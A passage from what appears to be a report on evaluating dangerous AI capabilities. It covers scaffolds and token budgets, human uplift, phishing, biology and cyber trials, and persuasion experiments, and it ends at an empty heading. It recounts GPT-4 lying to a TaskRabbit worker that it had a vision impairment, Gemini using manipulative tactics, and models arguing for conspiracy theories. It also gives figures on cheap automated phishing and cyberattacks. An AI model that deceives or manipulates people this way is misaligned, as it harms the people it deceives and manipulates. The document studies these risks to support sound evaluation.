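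*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's general scaffolds were holding more recent models back. It found no gap in a direct comparison with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which an adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

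METR measured how long a task each combination of model and scaffold could complete, then resampled the results many times to see how often the company's product did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result.

One explanation is that these products are designed for a user who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by writing a report that offered further help, although there was no user to respond. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 made for Codex, but doubted that it could complete tasks more than twice as long. The comparison suggests that a competent general scaffold may now bring out most of the capability that a polished commercial one can. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds that attackers might build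 for one kind of attack.

### Larger token budgets

Extra working time can raise scores even when the scaffold's design stays the same. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same ReAct-style scaffold and far more tokens than such tests usually allow. The scaffold summarised earlier parts of long conversations and let the models submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the usual token budget.

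| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

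The gains on the software tests are small partly because testers already allow large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

Letting models submit several answers helped on every test, but how much it would help in practice depends on whether the user can recognise a correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 when they did not. A hacker can often see whether an attack has worked, so the larger gain may be realistic for cyberattacks, but someone asking a difficult scientific question may have no way to check the answer. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, and solve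 rates on most tests fell when they scored only the first or last one.

The largest effects are in cybersecurity. AISI estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The estimate for the best recent models was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

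Ordinary criminals could afford such budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run at its 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The models needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of the study's tasks, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them.

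AISI still uses a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that these limits understate what models can do but make results comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. In simulated network attacks, performance still seemed to be rising at 100 million tokens. A capped score can show how fast models are improving, but it is poor evidence that a model is below a capability threshold.

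Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. When AISI raised the token budget to 50 million, the trend in time horizons over the past year became about 60% steeper. The advantage of specialised scaffolds over competent general ones may be fading, at least in software engineering, but the difference in performance between small and large token budgets is growing. A developer therefore can't assume that the elicitation gap, meaning the capability its tests miss, will shrink as its models improve.

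### Why the measurements disagree

Scaffolds matter most when a task has many steps, because the model can make more mistakes and has more chances to correct them. They may hardly matter when a model can answer in a single step. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) analysed 60,112 responses from six models to tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On average, ReAct lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, and so did a scaffold in which a critic reviewed each answer. Changing the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended shifted the score by about 5 to 20 points.

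Gringras's results do not contradict Starace's, because Gringras tested what models tend to say, not whether they can finish a long task. The ReAct scaffold provided a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, but the models used at least one of them in only about a quarter of the runs. Only one scaffold had a large average effect, lowering scores by 7.3 points. It split each question into parts and gave them to separate workers, most of which never saw the answer options. Its effect varied by model, and on sycophancy it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

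Capability tests show the same inconsistency between models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on a range of tests, often with both a general scaffold and one built for the test. The specialised scaffolds usually raised accuracy, but on GAIA they raised it for some models and lowered it for others. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. A tester who looks only at accuracy could miss such a saving, which might let someone with little money afford an otherwise expensive attack.

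Training may explain some of these differences. On one of the leaderboard's tests, Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that developers can train a model inside their own scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit the model, although the study's data can't show that Anthropic's models benefit from this. If they do, an outside evaluator with a general scaffold will underestimate some companies' models more than others'. METR found no advantage for Claude Code, which suggests that any such benefit depends on the task.

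*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight tests, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. A small selection of tasks was enough to predict how agents would rank on a full test, even with new scaffolds, but predictions of their scores became much less accurate. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold often reordered the models. The two findings are compatible because Ndzomga predicted the ranking of complete agents, each a model with its scaffold. Neither finding helps much in deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which depends on its score, not its rank.

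### Outdated tests in published papers

Thousands of academic papers offer evidence beyond companies' own tests of what AI can do, but many of them describe weak models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best one available to the public at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on an index of general capability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

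The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers do not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller in these papers because their dates are more accurate, or because researchers who report dates also choose newer models.

The index measures only the choice of model, so any losses from poor elicitation are additional. Readers often can't judge those losses. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say which conclusions would change with a better model or set-up. But a paper reporting that AI cannot do some dangerous task is weak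 evidence about current models unless it names the model, its settings and its tools.

### Across the threshold with the same model

In a hypothetical cyberattack, all ten steps must succeed. A developer treats a model as dangerous if it completes the attack at least 25% of the time. With ReAct, its model has an 80% chance of completing each step, so it completes the attack about 10.7% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). To allow for better elicitation, the developer doubles that figure to about 21% and concludes that the model is below the threshold.

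An outsider then adds a rater that detects half of the failed steps and lets the model retry each one once. The chance of completing a step rises to 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.88. The same model now completes the whole attack about 28% of the time (0.88 to the power of 10), which puts it over the threshold.

The rater made each step only 1.1 times as likely to succeed, but this gain compounds, making the whole attack 2.6 times as likely to succeed over ten steps, 6.7 times over twenty and 17 times over thirty. Real attacks do not consist of equal and independent steps, but the example shows why a margin that a developer chose after experiments on short tasks may be much too small for long ones.

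AISI's results suggest how far off a fixed margin could be. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million multiplied the time horizon by about seven. For a developer who had tested at the lower budget, a margin of one level on METR's scale (a fourfold increase) would have been too small, while two and a half levels (a 32-fold increase) would have been more than enough. The developer could not have known from the low-budget score alone how large a margin was needed.

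A developer can replace part of this guess with a measurement by running the model with several scaffolds and budgets and using the best score. If the score levels off as the budget grows, the margin only has to cover untried improvements, such as better scaffolds or further training. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the true figure could be well above it, and a standard margin is hard to defend. The developer also has to repeat the tests for each new model, which may make better use of the same tools and tokens and so need a wider margin.

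## Whether help from people adds to a model's capability or hides it

GPT-4 had a good deal of human help in one of the best-known demonstrations of an AI model acting on its own. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether it could acquire resources and copy itself. In one test, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve CAPTCHAs for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

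### Who did what on TaskRabbit

ARC Evals staff came up with the plan. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces the opening instructions, in which staff told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with a paid CAPTCHA-solving service, and that its task was to hire a person to create the account. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. ARC Evals had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out the model's commands by hand and typed back what each page showed.

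GPT-4 wrote the job advertisement, offered $20, chose a worker from the list and sent the details. Once the worker had created the account, GPT-4 tried to log in and was shown another CAPTCHA. It proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced that idea with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot, and the worker solved the puzzle.

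After the website responded with a second puzzle, the worker asked, half joking, whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was and make up an excuse, and nobody helped it with the lie. The worker solved the second puzzle too. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a tip, then went back to the login page, where the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test there, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

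People thought of hiring a TaskRabbit worker, and of going back to the same worker when GPT-4 got stuck. GPT-4 wrote competent messages and told a convincing lie. Boing Boing (2023) overstated the model's autonomy by describing the hiring as GPT-4's own reaction to a CAPTCHA it could not solve.

ARC Evals let staff step in when the model got stuck on something that seemed trivial, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That aim is sensible, but results obtained with help don't show what the model could do alone. For the group's next report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), staff stepped in only to get past refusals and didn't help when the model got stuck.

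### Four conditions and two differences

A single run with improvised help can't show how much the help mattered. For that, a tester has to compare results on the same task under different conditions:

- **H:** people alone, with ordinary tools such as a search engine
- **M:** the model alone, with its software scaffold
- **H+M:** people using the model
- **M with limited hints:** the model, plus a few hints that the tester fixes in advance and gives in every run

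Let P stand for the share of attempts that succeed. Two differences then answer two separate questions.

Uplift = P(H+M) − P(H)

Assistance gap = P(H+M) − P(M)

Uplift is how much better people perform with the model than without it, while the assistance gap is how much better the model performs with people's help than alone. The gap is negative when people hold the model back.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, people alone answer 10 correctly and the model alone answers 60. People who use the model keep 36 of its 60 correct answers and reject the other 24 because they distrust them or prefer something they found online. They also correct 2 of its 40 wrong answers. Their total is 38, which is 28 points above people alone (the uplift) and 22 points below the model alone (an assistance gap of −22). A tester who skipped the model-only condition would report that the model raises people's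 score to 38%, although anyone could reach 60% by copying its answers.

In general, if a model is right a share m of the time, and people keep a share k of its right answers and fix a share r of its wrong ones, then P(H+M) = km + r(1 − m). The assistance gap is therefore r(1 − m) − (1 − k)m, which is the share of answers people fix minus the share of right answers they discard. In the example, k is 0.6 and r is 0.05. At those rates, people slightly improve the results of a model that is right less than about 11% of the time and worsen the results of a model that is right more often. The gap can therefore turn negative as models improve, even if people use them as well as before.

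### Phishing emails with and without an editor

Phishing emails try to trick the recipient into clicking a link. A model can research a target, write the message and send it without human involvement, so researchers can compare all the conditions. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 101 people recruited around universities and randomly divided into four groups of about 25. Participants expected marketing emails and learned the real purpose afterwards. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar comparison that some of the same researchers ran a year earlier. The table shows the percentage of recipients who clicked.

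| Email | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28 | 12 |
| People using an expert method | 69–79 | 54 |
| Model alone | 30–44 | 54 |
| Model with human expertise | 43–81 | 56 |

In 2024 both uplift and the assistance gap were 2 points. In a group of 25, one person's click changes the click rate by about 4 points, so a 2-point difference is smaller than the effect of one person. The groups are too small to show that the gap is zero, since a rough 95% interval runs from about −26 to +30 points.

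The changes people made in the assisted group are better evidence that their help added little. They reworded 48% of the emails, usually changing only one or a few words, and corrected the research on the target for 8%. This took less than three minutes per email, compared with about 34 minutes to research and write one by hand.

Even the "fully automated" emails depended on some human work. The researchers wrote and tested a prompt of more than 2,000 characters, and the recipients gave their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find online. A criminal would need to write such a prompt only once, after which each email would cost about four cents. The human experts wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the model tailored each one, so the study does not show the best an expert could do with unlimited time.

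### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured both differences on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to weapons. Of the 57 novices they recruited, ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47 could program and usually did one long task in one condition. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models dated from the first half of 2025.

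Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. On a test about human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31% for experts without models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

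The novices do less well in the comparison with models alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in the last column, the difference in percentage points.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Assistance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 | −23.9 |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research) | 42.2 | 60.5 | −18.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 | +0.2 |
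| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 10.7 | +17.1 |

On the first two tests, people seem to have behaved as they did in the invented example. About 83% of those with models tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will discard some of both when they check, though checking is normally a good habit.

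The novices' 17-point lead over the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to credit to human judgement. The models alone answered from a single prompt, while the novices could consult several models, search the web and use a Google tool that writes research reports, so some of the lead may come from those tools. A few participants also found the questions posted online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that test early. The lead shrinks to about 7 points against the best single model, which scored 21.1%.

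Novices with models beat the control group on every set of tasks except one, a long virology problem on which they scored 53.4% and the controls 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it was the part of the work where a model would have helped most. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, which makes the result even less reliable.

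### Novices in a laboratory

AISI found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical laboratory work. They gave 153 novices an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the leading models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

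Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from chance. On cell culture, the task where most people succeeded, 68.8% of those with models finished, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

The trial does not rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range is somewhat reassuring about novices' use of mid-2025 models.

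A chatbot without a robot can't do laboratory work, so P(M) is zero, people can only add to it, and there is no assistance gap in the ordinary sense. The participants may still have missed much of the help the models could have given. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded a photograph for advice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. One of the trial's organisers points out in a METR post (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. The trials may therefore understate what the same model could do for people who had learned to use it well, or who had better tools built around it.

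### Hints and partial credit

So few people finished that the final score is little help in finding where the rest went wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, so the models helped people get started and get further, even though they did not help more people finish.

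In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the conversations and notebooks from one task, and this changed where people appeared to have failed. The task required people to choose components and a method before doing any laboratory work. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people who had access to models and requested materials chose correctly. Only 12 then succeeded, so poor laboratory technique had looked like the main obstacle.

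But many of the 56 had requested several sets of components, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that just 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Much of the failure came before the laboratory work, at a step done entirely on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. If all 60 people had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. The true number would probably be lower, since people who ended up with a bad plan may also have been worse in the laboratory.

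A tester can also find the step where a model fails by supplying the answers to individual steps. Suppose a task has three steps, and a model given the correct results of all earlier steps succeeds at 90%, 10% and 90% of them. It averages 63% across the steps but completes the whole task only about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the tester supplies the answer to the middle step, the completion rate rises to 81%, which shows that the model is weak at that step. Reporting either 81% or 63% as the model's ability would overstate it, because the model usually fails the middle step without help and so can't complete the harmful task.

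A one-sentence hint may be enough to correct a model's decision. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 points in real laboratory projects and asked each agent to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 40.8% of the criteria. The researchers then chose five key decisions that no agent had got right, and for each added one sentence directing Astra to evidence it already had. One told it to rank first the experiment "that could tell a cause from a bystander". Astra got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

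The hints contained no new biology, so Astra must have had the knowledge to make these decisions. Each hinted task had only one run, and Reilly and colleagues work for a company that sells this kind of data, but five reversals out of five are unlikely to be chance. However, whoever wrote the hints knew the right decision and could pick out the evidence that mattered, which is much of what an expert contributes. A novice who didn't know the right decision would not know which sentence to add.

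The scores also show a weakness of partial credit. Counting criteria gives a minor detail as much weight as the decision that determines the outcome. On one task, Astra had already met half of the criteria while getting the key decision wrong. On another, the hint corrected the decision but raised the score only from 35% to 40%.

Testers can see the effect of a hint by running a task with and without it. AISI has done this with a task in which a model retrieves genetic sequences from a database. In the easy version, the tester gives the model the database keys. In the hard version, the model has to work out which sequences it needs. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two long cyberattack scenarios, one with 32 steps and one with 7, in which models have to link the steps together themselves.

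Outside formal tests, people often supply help without anyone measuring it. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) examines a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory and produced a standard protein for $422 a gram, down from an earlier record of $698. People chose the problem and set the limits. The largest improvement came in the round when they gave GPT-5 internet access and data tools and also supplied better biological materials. No one tested the new materials without the new tools, so it is impossible to tell from that round how much of the improvement was GPT-5's.

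### Which comparison fits which threat

If the concern is that someone will misuse a model, the relevant quantity is uplift, and the people in the trial have to resemble the people in the threat model. The laboratory trial tested novices, and its results can't substitute for a trial of expert teams designing new weapons, which METR notes would be much harder to run.

For tasks done on a computer, a tester should also measure the model alone and use the higher of P(H+M) and P(M), because a user who learns that the model does better alone can stop interfering. An average across participants can similarly understate what an attacker could achieve, since the attacker may be much better at using models than the typical participant.

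If the worry is a model acting on its own, the right condition is M, with a good scaffold and no hints. People may still play a part. GPT-4 found and dealt with the TaskRabbit worker as an autonomous model might, so the worker's labour does not count against its autonomy. The researcher's sentence does count against it, because a model acting on its own would have no researcher to write that sentence.

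Many realistic attacks lie between these two cases. A criminal might pick a target, start an agent and step in only when it stalls. CTech, a technology news site, reports that in a study by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, AI agents broke into systems quickly and cheaply when a person had named the target. When the agents had a broad environment and no target, their success rate fell sharply and each successful break-in cost two to two and a half times as much. They spread their efforts too thinly or kept repeating a failed approach. Naming a target takes little skill, so testers who withheld it would underestimate how much the model could help a criminal, though supplying it would lead them to overestimate what the model could do alone.

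Few threats directly match the condition with limited hints, but it can serve as an early warning. A hint that helps on many tasks, such as advice to separate causes from incidental factors, can be built into a scaffold, whereas an expert has to supply a new hint each time if it fits only one task.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

In phishing, the model needed human expertise in the 2023 study but hardly benefited from it in the 2024 study. The two studies used different recipients and emails, so the direction of the change is more informative than its exact size.

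The change in cybersecurity was larger and quicker. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial for AISI with 157 people, half of whom could use leading chatbots. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly insignificant uplift. Novices gained 18 percentage points on the easiest of three simulated attacks, and people with technical backgrounds gained 5. Almost nobody completed the harder two, with or without AI. Half of the people with chatbots had at least one request refused, which slowed some of them down.

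RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while participants in the trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people did little more than deal with frozen processes.

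This does not prove that the participants masked what their chatbots could do, because the agents used newer models and Claude Code let them run commands directly, which a chatbot can't do. One agent also built on progress that an earlier agent had left on the target system. Separating the effects of better models, better software and removing the person would require running the old models in the new scaffold. Still, a developer who cited the trial in June 2026 as evidence of low risk would have been relying on results from people who did far worse than an agent almost anyone could install. None of these tests included defenders who fight back, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests must.

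In biology the evidence is more mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the laboratory trial, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. Both changes should help novices most, since they are the least able to catch an error or phrase a question well. It would take another trial to establish whether the better advice leads more people to succeed in the laboratory.

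Human direction still made a large difference in *LabBench* in September 2026, when agents from five companies met none of the 13 criteria about which experiment to do first. By then, Astra had broken into a hardened browser with no ideas from its supervisors. A browser attack gives quick, clear feedback, so a model can try something else when an approach fails, whereas it may take weeks to find out that an experiment on living cells was the wrong one.

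## How to test whether a model can persuade or manipulate people

Manipulation is often meant to change a belief, such as a voter's opinion of a policy or a saver's confidence in an investment. Such changes are harder to see than the clicks researchers can count in a phishing trial. Researchers have to measure what people believe before and after they talk to a model, and work out how much of the change the model caused.

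### The standard experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can turn people against a planned railway. They first ask each participant to rate their support for it from 0 to 100, then assign people to groups at random. One group discusses the railway with a chatbot told to argue against it. Another talks to a human persuader with the same aim, and a third reads a page of arguments against the railway. Everyone then rates the railway again. Finally, the researchers offer participants a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving part of their pay to a campaign.

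The first rating makes it possible to see whose views changed and in which direction. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more open-minded than the others. The action matters because moving a slider takes no effort, and some participants may move it to please the researchers.

People who rate something twice often change their answer without any persuasion, so the change in the chatbot group means little until researchers compare it with the change in another group. The choice of comparison can make the same chatbot look powerful or ordinary. In this invented example, 50% of the people who talk to the chatbot change sides:

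| Comparison group | Share who change sides | Chatbot's lead | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 20% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| A page of one-sided arguments | 35% | 15 points | 1.9 |
| A human persuader | 45% | 5 points | 1.2 |

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If one group has a 50% chance of the outcome (odds of 1) and another has a 20% chance (odds of 0.25), the odds ratio is 4. An odds ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

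The right comparison depends on what the person in the threat model would do without AI. For someone who would otherwise hand out leaflets, the comparison is with a page of text, and for an organisation with trained callers, it is with a human persuader. Even a chatbot that only matches a human persuader could add to the danger, because one person can run thousands of copies at once.

### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

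*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments of this kind on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering three topics in three countries. The researchers, who work for Google, recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

In the public policy studies, each participant considered a proposal for their own country, such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus, which was about $3, to a campaign group. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could ask to discuss the strategy with a financial adviser, and could stake a further $1 bonus on it. In the health studies, people chose between two food supplements, one stronger but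 with more side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. Participants learned at the end that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious.

About a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these people, Akbulut and colleagues instructed Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics, which they call explicit steering. For the other half, they gave Gemini only the goal and instructed it not to invent information or deceive anyone, which they call non-explicit steering.

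The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. A belief counted as strengthened if the person started out neutral or on the side that the model or cards favoured, then moved at least halfway from their first rating to that end of the scale. It counted as flipped if they started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, with odds ratios relative to the cards in brackets.

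| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Policy | 47 | 55 (1.39) | 56 (1.46) |
| | Finance | 17 | 42 (3.53) | 49 (4.76) |
| | Health | 58 | 50 (0.73) | 59 (1.04) |
| Belief flipped | Policy | 31 | 46 (1.83) | 49 (2.10) |
| | Finance | 35 | 62 (3.05) | 65 (3.44) |
| | Health | 46 | 41 (0.79) | 55 (1.42) |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | Policy | 34 | 39 (1.25) | 40 (1.34) |
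| | Finance | 17 | 19 (1.16) | 20 (1.20) |
| | Health | 20 | 21 (1.05) | 21 (1.07) |
| Committed money | Policy | 12 | 15 (1.25) | 15 (1.25) |
| | Finance | 52 | 60 (1.38) | 62 (1.52) |
| | Health | 10 | 10 (1.02) | 11 (1.16) |

Gemini changed beliefs more than it changed actions. In policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards on beliefs and petitions, but the gain in donations was not statistically significant. In finance, both versions changed beliefs and led more people to stake their bonus, but neither significantly affected requests for advice. In health, only the version with manipulative instructions did better than the cards, and only at flipping beliefs. The other version was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

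With manipulative instructions, Gemini's odds ratio was highest in finance, even though it strengthened the beliefs of a smaller share of people there (49%) than in policy or health. The odds ratio was high because the cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of people in finance, compared with 58% in health. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the odds ratio in finance would have been 0.71 instead of 4.76.

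Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually appealing because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, while the finance cards gave analysts' views. Another possible reason is that a conversation helps people with technical financial details more than a card does. In that case, some of the effect in finance would come from explanation rather than manipulation.

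The odds ratios combine data from the three countries. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US, while most differences between the UK and the US were not significant. Indian participants were more likely to take both kinds of action in policy and health, but fewer strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their view of a policy and to donate.

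These comparisons pool people from different conditions, so they do not show that Gemini's advantage over the cards was larger in one country than in another. Participants in India may have been more willing to sign and pay regardless of what they had read, and the policies and funds also differed by country. Still, the same outcomes varied so much between countries that a developer cannot assume a result from Britain holds in India.

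### Frequent attempts and successful ones

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another language model check Gemini's messages from the policy studies for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning another group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its messages when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal.

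The instructions to manipulate made manipulative messages more than three times as common but hardly changed people's beliefs or actions. In policy, the model with these instructions flipped 49% of opposing beliefs and the model without them flipped 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences in strengthened beliefs, petitions and donations could also be due to chance. A tester who counted only manipulative messages would have rated the model with the instructions as far more dangerous, although both versions had about the same effect on people.

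The instructions did make a difference in health, where they raised the rate of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%, and in finance, where they raised the rate of strengthened beliefs from 42% to 49%. It is unclear whether manipulative tactics were responsible, because the researchers counted tactics only in policy, the subject on which they had checked the judge. In health, people also found the version with manipulative instructions more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8), more helpful and less repetitive, which may partly explain why it persuaded more of them.

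In the policy conversations, people changed their beliefs more often when Gemini had maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources, and less often when it had appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt when a person was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain why fewer people changed their beliefs.

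The judge is also a source of error. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time on difficult ones. People often disagree about whether a warning is fair or an appeal to fear. Small differences in propensity between models are therefore hard to interpret.

Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to simulated users, which were language models playing people with different levels of knowledge and resistance. With manipulative instructions, 64.5% of Gemini's messages to simulated users were manipulative, compared with 30.3% of its messages to real people. Without those instructions, the shares were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think the simulated users behaved differently from real people and so drew different replies from the model. Simulations are cheap, and testers can use harsher instructions than they could ethically use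 with people. But a simulated user's change of answer is only a prediction of what a person might do, and in these simulations even the rate of manipulation attempts was too high.

Propensity and efficacy both affect how much harm a model could do. If N people talk to a model, it tries to influence a share q of them, and each attempt raises the chance of a changed belief by d, then the expected number of extra changed beliefs is N × q × d. With a million users, a model that tries to influence 1% of them and raises the chance by 10 percentage points changes 1,000 beliefs on average, while a model that tries to influence half of them and raises the chance by only 1 point changes 5,000.

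For deliberate misuse, q depends mostly on the person who writes the instructions, so testers should concentrate on efficacy and use whichever instructions work best. For manipulation that nobody asked for, they also need to know q, which depends on the model and the subject. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that in August 2025 four leading models almost always agreed to argue for controversial claims and conspiracy theories, but did so less often on clearly harmful topics. In the later round, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had become worse.

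### Facts, training and human rivals

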